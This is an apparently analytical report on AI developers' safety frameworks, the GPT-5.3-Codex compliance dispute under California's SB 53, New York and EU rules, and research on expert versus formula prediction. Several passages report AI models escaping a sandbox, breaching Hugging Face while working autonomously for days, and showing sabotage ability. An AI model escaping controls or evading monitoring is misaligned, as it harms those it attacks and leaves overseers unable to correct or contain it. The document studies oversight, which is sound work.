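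OpenAI has started to describe what might replace the thresholds. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case of the kind that Google DeepMind requires at its critical levels. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power. It was still working on a framework to formalize the practice.

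The second pause ended on October 1, and in November OpenAI published more of its current rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test whether they could get out. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. A central system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 also reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI has introduced safety cases, and it reviews each model before staff can use it and again before the public can.

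These rules are easier to check than a capability threshold. An auditor can time how long a shutdown takes, but no one can directly measure whether a model could attack "many" hardened systems. The rules also take effect before anyone has decided how capable a model is, so they protect against a mistaken determination. But a review before release is another judgment by the company, and how strict it is depends on the reviewers.

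Outsiders may soon see more of how OpenAI makes that judgment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire had begun examining its work from inside the company in mid-November. They will assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but OpenAI's summary of their task does not mention its capability determinations. OpenAI promised in August to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, but it does not appear to have released a successor to version 2 by early December. If so, the framework still requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified a standard, which the framework does not yet contain.

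## The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute and the laws that hold developers to their frameworks

In February 2026, seven months before it released Astra, OpenAI was accused of breaking its own Preparedness Framework. Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Whether OpenAI had followed its framework depended on the interpretation of a few words in a table.

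### A precautionary rating and a missing safeguard

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5. OpenAI's staff had studied past cyber attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. They chose one set of tests for each skill, and the model was the first to pass the cut-offs on all three, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios in simulated computer networks, compared with 8 for the previous Codex model.

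OpenAI regarded passing all three sets as necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defences of a hardened target. The model also solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, the test of long attacks in which Astra later completed nine out of ten. OpenAI therefore treated the model as High only as a precaution. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'" on X, as Fortune (2026) reported.

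Under the framework, a High rating in cybersecurity requires strong security, safeguards against malicious users, and safeguards against misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The misalignment safeguards mostly concern what happens inside OpenAI, where a model that is good at hacking might break out of its test environment or disable the software that monitors it.

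OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but it reviewed the activity afterwards and could not stop harm as it happened. OpenAI conceded in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. It added that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this.

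On February 10, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a High model without the required safeguards. The group argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for working unaided. It also said that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. A spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy on proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

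### What the disputed words support

OpenAI set out its obligations in a table, with separate columns for the capability threshold, the risks at that threshold, and the safeguards. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column includes "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The words OpenAI relies on, "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", are in the risk column, where they introduce the danger that a model could get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring.

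The Midas Project reads the table as requiring every listed safeguard once a model reaches the threshold, with the risk column only explaining why. OpenAI reads each safeguard as addressing the risk described beside it, so a model that cannot create the risk does not need the safeguard. The heading of the safeguards column slightly supports OpenAI's reading, because it labels the entries "risk-specific" guidelines. That reading would also be a sensible policy, and OpenAI's drafters may well have intended it.

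An appendix to the framework counts against OpenAI, however. It lists arguments OpenAI could use to show that its misalignment safeguards were good enough. One is that the model lacks autonomous capability, which OpenAI would support with tests of long-range autonomy. So OpenAI treated a lack of autonomy as a way of meeting the requirement. The main table requires misalignment safeguards for a High model only in cybersecurity. If that requirement applied only to autonomous models, OpenAI could never have used the argument and would have had little reason to list it.

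Another table, on capabilities OpenAI was still researching, is less clear. In the entry for long-range autonomy, OpenAI wrote that it would require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model was High or Critical in any area. This could apply to every such model, or only to those that also have long-range autonomy, since the column lists "potential" responses to each capability.

The text supports the Midas Project's view that the requirement applied, fairly strongly but not beyond argument. It is more favourable to OpenAI on how much the requirement involved, since OpenAI could have complied by writing a report that argued, with good evidence, that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to be dangerous.

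OpenAI's published evidence was weak. In the model's system card, the company admitted that it had no robust tests or cut-offs for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a public benchmark of computer tasks. The same card described the model's results in the simulated networks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model was better at sabotage than earlier models, and noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do. None of this shows that GPT-5.3-Codex could have carried out a serious attack on OpenAI by itself. Apollo found little covert deception, and its sabotage results came from short tests in which it explicitly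 instructed the model to do harm.

OpenAI was also inconsistent about uncertainty. It treated the model as having High cyber ability because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy, which it could not properly rule out either. The cyber rating called for misuse safeguards that OpenAI had spent months building, while the autonomy finding exempted it from misalignment safeguards that it did not have.

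OpenAI reinterpreted the clause, and it deserves credit for disclosing this on the day of the launch, before anyone had complained. But it discovered the ambiguity when the clause first applied to one of its models, and it chose the interpretation it could already satisfy.

### No ruling and no new wording

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, enforces SB 53. In February his office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. A week later Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme (Hu, Dastin and Cherney, 2026, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*). No public ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed.

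The argument returned in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity, and the models had reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's position in February had also rested on its estimate of what a model could do.

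The Critical threshold was also hard to apply as worded. Several experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached it. Johnston thought so on a plain reading, but pointed out that a model must find exploits "of all severity levels" and that it was unclear whether the ones used against Hugging Face qualified. OpenAI did not answer the question.

Regulators responded more visibly to the break-in than to the February allegation. In August, state attorneys general told OpenAI in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. By early September, Bonta had opened an investigation into the breach, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

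In February OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the document, but the disputed words remain in version 2. In practice, OpenAI has moved closer to what the Midas Project wanted. For Astra, it strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment", according to OpenAI's *Safety overview*.

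### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its obligations fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these large developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework describes how the developer sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, governs its decisions and manages risks from models it uses internally. The law leaves the choice of thresholds and safeguards to the developer.

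If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the other steps it took under the framework. It must also send summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally to the state, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, but the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

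For GPT-5.3-Codex, all of this depends on how the disputed table is read. If the framework already meant what OpenAI said it did, OpenAI complied and its note changed nothing. If it meant what the Midas Project said, OpenAI broke it, and the note was arguably a material change that required OpenAI to publish a revised framework and a justification by early March. Even then, OpenAI could defend its statement that it had complied as a reasonable reading made in good faith.

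A company therefore takes on more legal risk by making a clear promise than by making a vague one. A court can tell whether a company halted development at a threshold as promised, but would struggle to show that it broke a promise to use holistic judgment. Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little of companies, which choose their own safety plan, describe it honestly and may change it as needed.

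The rules on incidents are also narrow. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents mainly involve deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions, yet OpenAI did not have to report it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considered it strong but that more work was needed.

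SB 53's whistleblower protections may reveal more about overrides, because employees are the people most likely to see one. A developer may not punish staff who work on critical safety risks for reporting it to the Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible managers, if the staff have reasonable cause to believe the developer has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An employee who watched executives reject the safety group's advice could therefore report this, but might not be protected if the framework allowed the executives to reject it.

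The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for OpenAI or Google it is a far smaller share. The law restricts a developer's determination only as far as the developer's own framework does, and beyond that it requires disclosure.

### New York's RAISE Act

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have ruled that a developer's determination was wrong even if the developer had fully followed its own procedure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law much closer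 to California's.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Framework | Publish it and comply with it | Publish it and comply with it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protections | No specific protections |
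| Oversight | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The new office is the most promising difference. A specialized regulator that reads every developer's framework could notice when one company quietly starts interpreting its rules more loosely than its rivals do, whereas an attorney general tends to get involved after a complaint. But New York, like California, lets the company decide whether its model has reached a capability threshold. RAISE mainly requires developers to disclose their rules and follow them.

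### The European Code of Practice

The European Union comes closer to restricting the judgment itself. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large-scale harm to public safety. Following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is one way to show compliance. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still satisfy the Act by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI only its safety and security chapter. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

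Under the safety and security chapter, a company must decide what risk it will accept before it decides about a particular model. For each systemic risk, it defines measurable tiers, usually based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must explain how it will use these tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable. If tiers do not suit a risk, the company can use other criteria but must justify them.

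The company then assesses the model and adds a safety margin. The margin has to allow for abilities that testers failed to draw out, improvements after the assessment and safeguards that might fail. This requirement would have made OpenAI's position on GPT-5.3-Codex harder to defend, because a company without robust tests of autonomy should need a wide margin before it relies on a model's apparent lack of autonomy.

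If the risk is still unacceptable after this, the company may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. It must add safeguards or restrict the model, then assess it again. If it does go ahead, it must give the EU's AI Office a model report by the time of release, though it can get a short extension in some cases. There it explains why the risk is acceptable, what margin it used, what could make the justification fail and how it reached the decision. It must also report serious incidents, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

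Signatories also need qualified independent evaluators to test the model, unless they can show that it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. The first exception again depends on the signatories' judgment, since they have to decide which models are comparable.

The Code therefore restricts when and how a company makes the judgment, and a company that follows it cannot proceed if its model fails the company's own criteria. But the company writes those criteria and chooses the size of the margin. The AI Office can challenge both, while SB 53 does not clearly let any American regulator do the same. The public sees much less than the AI Office, which receives the full model reports, because companies publish at most a summary.

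### How OpenAI maps its practice to the rules

OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28. The document serves as OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the longer framework it keeps for the EU Code.

| Legal requirement | What OpenAI wrote | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable risk tiers (EU) | Three tiers each for cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control, with test cut-offs set beforehand | The cut-offs themselves; its approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory |
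| Safety margin (EU) | It has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out | How large the margin is, and when it applies |
| Written justification (EU) | It records why the risk is acceptable and what might change this | Outside experts contribute "as available and appropriate" |
| Risks from internal use (SB 53) | It covers models used internally "in some cases", for risks from evading oversight | Which cases |

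The new document still relies on "holistic judgment", so it does not narrow OpenAI's discretion over how to interpret test results. But it covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

The top two cyber tiers are close to High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI did not attach the same obligations to them. It promises "appropriate" safeguards and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Neither tier requires a halt to development or specifically requires misalignment safeguards. A model "may be approved" for further development when its remaining risk is acceptable.

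In February the Midas Project argued that SB 53 had made the Preparedness Framework legally binding. Since May, OpenAI has named a different document as its SB 53 framework, and that document lacks the disputed promise. OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework, including where its practices go beyond the law, and that the two documents "together describe" what it does. A prosecutor could argue from that phrase that both documents are binding, and OpenAI could reply that only its named SB 53 framework is. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in, so OpenAI would still risk breaking the law if it claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it.

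### The White House accord

The newest instrument is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026 (*What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, 2026). The administration calls all AI "super intelligence". In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the auditor deadline.

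These commitments do not restrict what a company may conclude about a model, and breaking them is not illegal. Audits also do not inform the public unless the auditors publish what they find. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, auditors could still check when OpenAI's staff first noticed the ambiguity, who chose the reading, and whether anyone had written down the evidence on autonomy before the launch. They would need access to the decision itself. If the standards only require them to confirm that a procedure exists, they will learn as little about determinations as the annual reviewers did under Anthropic's old policy.

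## Experts against formulas: the research on clinical and actuarial prediction

AI developers decide for themselves when their judgment should outweigh a test score, and nobody has counted how often they are right. In other fields, psychologists have spent more than 70 years comparing the predictions people make by judgment with those of a fixed formula, and the formula has usually done at least as well.

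### Meehl's question

Paul Meehl, a psychologist and practising therapist, asked in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* whether clinical or mechanical methods predict better. In clinical prediction, a psychologist might read a patient's test results and case history and judge from the whole picture whether the patient will recover. In mechanical, or actuarial, prediction, a hospital could instead enter the same facts into a formula that always gives the same output for the same inputs.

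*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) explains that clinical and actuarial prediction differ in how they combine information, whatever its source. A formula can include a clinician's impression that a patient seems hostile, scored from one to five. In one early study of patients who had received shock therapy, the equation used rough impressions of this sort and still did much better than the hospital's staff.

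To compare the methods fairly, researchers give a clinician and a formula the same evidence about each case in a set, such as 500 discharged patients, and score both sets of predictions against what happened. They must test the formula on different patients from the ones used to build it, because a formula can be made to fit coincidences in the original cases.

When Meehl wrote his book, he found only about 20 studies comparing clinicians with formulas. Robyn Dawes wrote in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that by 1965 Meehl knew of just one in which the clinicians had predicted better, and that another psychologist soon disputed it. In 1989, Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed nearly 100 comparisons in the journal *Science* and reported that the formula had done as well as or better than the people in virtually every one.

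In many of these studies, formulas and people did about equally well. William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the counting method, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and people were clearly better in 6% to 16%, so people did about as well or better in more than half. Meehl described the evidence more starkly in a 1996 preface to his book, putting the share of studies favouring clinicians at no more than 5% (quoted in Pollock, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*).

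Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reached a similar result for mental health. They combined 67 studies from 56 years of research, and in the most rigorous studies, formulas were 13% more accurate than clinicians. If a clinician is right for 60 patients in 100, a formula that is 13% more accurate would be right for roughly 68.

When a formula and an expert predict equally well, most fields have good reason to use the formula, because it costs less than the expert's time. That saving hardly matters to an AI developer, which can easily spare a few days of its executives' time before a major launch. The ties Grove found suggest that careful people can often match a formula, but they give no reason to expect people to do better than one.

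There are exceptions in medical diagnosis. In the few studies that have compared diagnostic rules with doctors' judgment, the rules have rarely been superior. Often the main difference was how readily each method classified a patient as ill, so one missed fewer diseases and the other produced fewer false alarms.

### Why formulas win

Part of the explanation is that people are inconsistent. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Each had rated 861 patients using their scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He did not use information about which patients were actually psychotic to calculate these weights.

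Even so, 25 of the 29 formulas predicted the true diagnosis better than the psychologists they were modeled on. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When Goldberg built each formula from only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, 72% of the formulas were still more accurate than the psychologists.

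An equation in the paper shows where the advantage comes from:

Δ = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Δ is how much better the formula predicts the diagnosis than the person does. Rₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, and G is how closely the sum based on the person's weights tracks that best sum. Rₛ is how well a weighted sum reproduces the person's ratings. It would be 1 for a person who applied the same weights every time, so the first term is the accuracy people lose by departing from their own weights. C represents valid insight that no weighted sum can capture, such as noticing an informative combination of scores, and the second term is the accuracy they regain through that insight.

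For the average psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Departing from their own weights lowered the psychologists' accuracy by about 0.072, and insight raised it by about 0.046, so the formula was more accurate by just under 0.03. The psychologists did have useful information that the formula left out, but they lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from that information.

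Averaging can remove much of this inconsistency without a formula. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the correlation rose to 0.35, above that of the typical formula. This was still lower than the 0.39 of the best individual psychologist and the 0.44 of a simple formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others.

People also weight evidence badly. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this by building formulas with random weights. They chose only the direction of each weight, so that higher test scores, for example, predicted better grades. The table shows the average correlation between predictions and true outcomes in the five studies that Dawes reports.

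| What people predicted | People | Formulas imitating them | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
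| Values of shapes, set by the experimenters | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Formulas with random weights did at least as well as people in every study, and formulas with equal weights did better. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing which facts matter and at reading them, but bad at combining them. In a study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and then rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on their recorded observations did.

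A formula also applies the same standard to every case, whereas a person who has approved ten borderline cases may come to regard the eleventh as normal.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the standard argument for overrides. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, based on his age, his academic field and how introverted he is. Then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Nobody should still believe the 90%, because the broken leg will keep him at home. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have shown up in the data.

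People see exceptions, or "broken legs", where there are none. For example, people might be allowed to reverse a formula's yes-or-no predictions whenever they think they have spotted an exception. If the formula makes 1,000 predictions, is wrong in the 20 cases with a real broken leg, and is right in 80% of the other 980, it gets 784 right before any reversals.

| What people override | Overrides | Share of overrides that are right | Correct predictions |
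|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – | 784 |
| The 20 real broken legs | 20 | 100% | 804 |
| The 20 real ones and 30 imagined ones | 50 | 52% | 786 |
| The 20 real ones and 80 imagined ones | 100 | 36% | 756 |

Each imagined broken leg has an 80% chance of spoiling a correct prediction and a 20% chance of fixing a wrong one by luck. With 30 of them, people lose nearly everything they gained from the real exceptions. With 80, they do worse than if they had never overridden the formula, even though they caught every real broken leg. Overriding yes-or-no predictions improves accuracy only if more than half the overrides are right, although a lower share can be worthwhile when one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other.

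In their 1989 review, Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions and make more bad corrections than good ones. They suggested that clinicians might beat the formula if they overrode it less often, but nobody had properly tested this idea.

### Experiments with limited adjustment

An organization could ban overrides, but people may then abandon the formula. Dawes saw a hospital in Ann Arbor stop using the 0.44 formula for psychosis because it made obvious errors, although neither he nor Goldberg knew of any clinician who did better. Experience doesn't seem to make people trust formulas more. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on a formula's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

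*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect formula if they could change its answers a little. Volunteers saw nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students and predicted the students' percentile ranks on a maths test. They could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They earned more money for more accurate predictions.

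In the first experiment, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its answers unchanged. When they could move each answer by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could change 10 of the 20 answers by any amount, 73% did. In a second experiment, with 816 people, having some control seemed to matter to people, but the amount did not. About 70% chose the model whether they could move its answers by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, compared with 47% when they could change nothing.

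A third experiment compared the accuracy of different methods. People first made ten predictions, for which they were also paid based on accuracy, and then chose how to make ten more. Some had the option to adjust the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles, and others to adjust them freely.

| Method chosen | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.20 |
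| Model, adjusted freely | 20.25 |
| Own predictions only | 24.50 |

People picked their own methods, so the differences in the table may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. But the experimenters randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment did better overall. The gap between limited adjustment and the unchanged model was small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment gives little reason to think that people's adjustments improved the model's predictions. Limiting the adjustments helped by reducing the damage they did and by making people willing to use the model at all.

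Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge the limitation most relevant to an AI developer, which is that their volunteers had no information the model lacked. Where people do have such information, a tight cap on adjustments could reduce accuracy. A limit of 10 percentiles would be useless in the broken-leg example, where the professor's chance of going to the cinema should fall from 90% to almost nothing. Letting people overrule a fixed number of cases by any amount works better for broken legs. It also suits capability thresholds better, because a yes-or-no determination cannot be adjusted by a few points. But the volunteers could overrule half of the model's answers, and a limit that loose would hardly constrain a company that makes only a few determinations a year.

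### When intuition deserves trust

The strongest defence of expert judgment comes partly from Daniel Kahneman, one of its best-known critics, who had spent his career documenting errors of judgment. He wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) with Gary Klein, who had studied how people such as firefighters make good decisions under pressure. They had tried to find out why they disagreed, but reported that they largely agreed.

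They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the expert must have had a good chance to learn its regularities, usually through long practice with prompt feedback. Experienced nurses in neonatal units can sometimes tell that a baby has an infection before the blood tests show it, because they have watched many babies and found out soon afterwards which ones were ill. Stock pickers also get plenty of feedback, but prices are too unpredictable for them to learn much from it. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is reliable, because people can feel equally sure in both situations.

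Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under particular conditions. This view helps explain Meehl's results, because a psychologist who predicts that a patient will recover may never hear what happened after the patient left the hospital.

### How far this applies to capability thresholds

Meehl's evidence does not show that a company should obey its capability thresholds. Researchers could check the formulas in these studies because they knew which patients were psychotic and which students got good grades, but nobody can check a capability threshold this way. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a score above 31% on virology troubleshooting suggests that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but nobody knows how many models above that score could do so.

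Companies also have too few cases to build a better formula. Dawes reports that calculated weights do better than equal ones only with at least 15 to 20 cases for each input to the formula. OpenAI used four laboratory troubleshooting tests on GPT-6 Astra, so calculating proper weights for them would require 60 to 80 models whose real danger it already knew.

Dawes argues that a simple formula can still help when nobody can measure the outcome. One of his examples is a dispute in Denver, where the police wanted a new type of bullet and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what mattered to them, and the policymakers named the bullet's power to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these three points, which the researchers weighted equally because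 the policymakers could not agree on different weights. The city adopted the highest-scoring bullet, which was better at stopping people than the one the police were using and less likely to injure them seriously.

A developer could divide the work in the same way, but it would have to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, while Denver only had to find the best bullet available. Dawes defends judging formulas by correlation because most social decisions also involve picking the better options from a set. Adding up test scores might rank ten models fairly reliably from least to most dangerous, but the ranking would not show which of them had crossed the threshold, so someone would still have to set the cut-off by judgment.

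Executives should not simply rely on their instincts, which also fail Kahneman and Klein's test. If a company wrongly clears a model, a serious attack may never happen, or may happen years later with no obvious link to the model. If it adds safeguards and nothing goes wrong, it cannot tell whether they were needed. Experience can even mislead, as in Dawes's example of a waiter who expects certain customers to tip badly, serves them carelessly and takes the small tip as proof that he was right. An executive who has cleared five models without a disaster may also feel proved right, although five dangerous models might have had the same record if nobody had tried to misuse them.

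Some of the experts who advise the executives are in a much better position. A biologist who has spent years rescuing failed experiments has learned from thousands of results which advice works. A security researcher finds out within minutes whether an exploit runs. Their judgment deserves a lot of weight on whether Astra's laboratory advice is sound or its attack on a browser is real. It deserves less weight on whether several such findings together show that Astra has crossed a threshold, because none of these experts has ever found out whether such a conclusion was right. The doctors who read the biopsies were also better at recognizing evidence than at combining it.

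Real broken-leg cases are probably much more common in AI testing than in Meehl's clinics. Models refuse questions, memorize answers, and acquire abilities that no test covers. Astra's score of 0.0% on the protein-binding test was a broken leg, because guessing would have scored higher. Frequent exceptions strengthen the case for overrides. If 200 of the 1,000 cases in the earlier example had involved real broken legs, people who caught them all and imagined 80 more would have gained 152 correct predictions.

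The professor's broken leg suggests a way to tell a real exception from a convenient one. It was a fact about him on that particular evening, and anyone could check it. A model's refusal to answer a quarter of the questions is the same kind of fact. The objection that multiple-choice questions are nothing like laboratory work applies to every model that takes the test, so it is a criticism of the test. If the company believes this objection, it should change the test for all models, including those that passed, rather than raise the objection only when a model has scored too high.

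The people in these studies also had little reason to prefer one answer. Goldberg's psychologists gained nothing by calling a patient neurotic, but a developer's executives can launch a product if they find that the model has not crossed a threshold. The research therefore measures honest mistakes, and self-interest would add more. That self-interest weakens the case for downward overrides more than the case for upward ones, which usually cost the company money.

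Self-interest also limits how much a company gains by consulting more people. Averaging worked for Goldberg because the psychologists rated patients separately and their random errors cancelled out. Anthropic could get part of that benefit from its staff surveys by counting everyone's first answer. But averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares, and everyone in those surveys worked for the company whose model they were judging.

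## What happened when officials and managers overrode risk scores

Probation services, courts and employers often score people with a fixed formula and then let staff overrule the result. Some have recorded thousands of these overrides and their outcomes, so researchers can check how often the staff were right. No AI developer has such records. In most of the studies, overrides made predictions less accurate. But a minority of judges did better than an algorithm when they overrode it, and some officials had aims that the formula ignored.

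### Probation officers who raised the risk level

The largest studies come from the US federal probation system. Officers there score each person they supervise on 15 factors, such as criminal history, employment and drug problems, using a tool called the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). The total, from 0 to 18, puts the person at one of four risk levels, and that level guides how closely the officer supervises them. An officer who thinks the score is misleading can choose a different level if a supervisor agrees.

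Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, followed 58,524 people for a year after their first assessments in 2012 and 2013. Officers overrode 9.4% of the scores. They raised the risk level in 98% of these cases, and to high in about 60%.

If the officers had noticed dangers that the score did not reflect, the people they moved to high risk should have reoffended about as often as people whose scores were already high. The table shows how many were arrested again within a year.

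| Level according to the score | Officer kept the level | Officer raised it to high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | – |

People whom officers moved to high risk reoffended at the same rate as others at their original risk level. This was also true of violent crime. Among people with low scores, 0.6% were arrested for a violent offence, whether or not an officer had moved them to high risk, compared with 8.7% of people with high scores.

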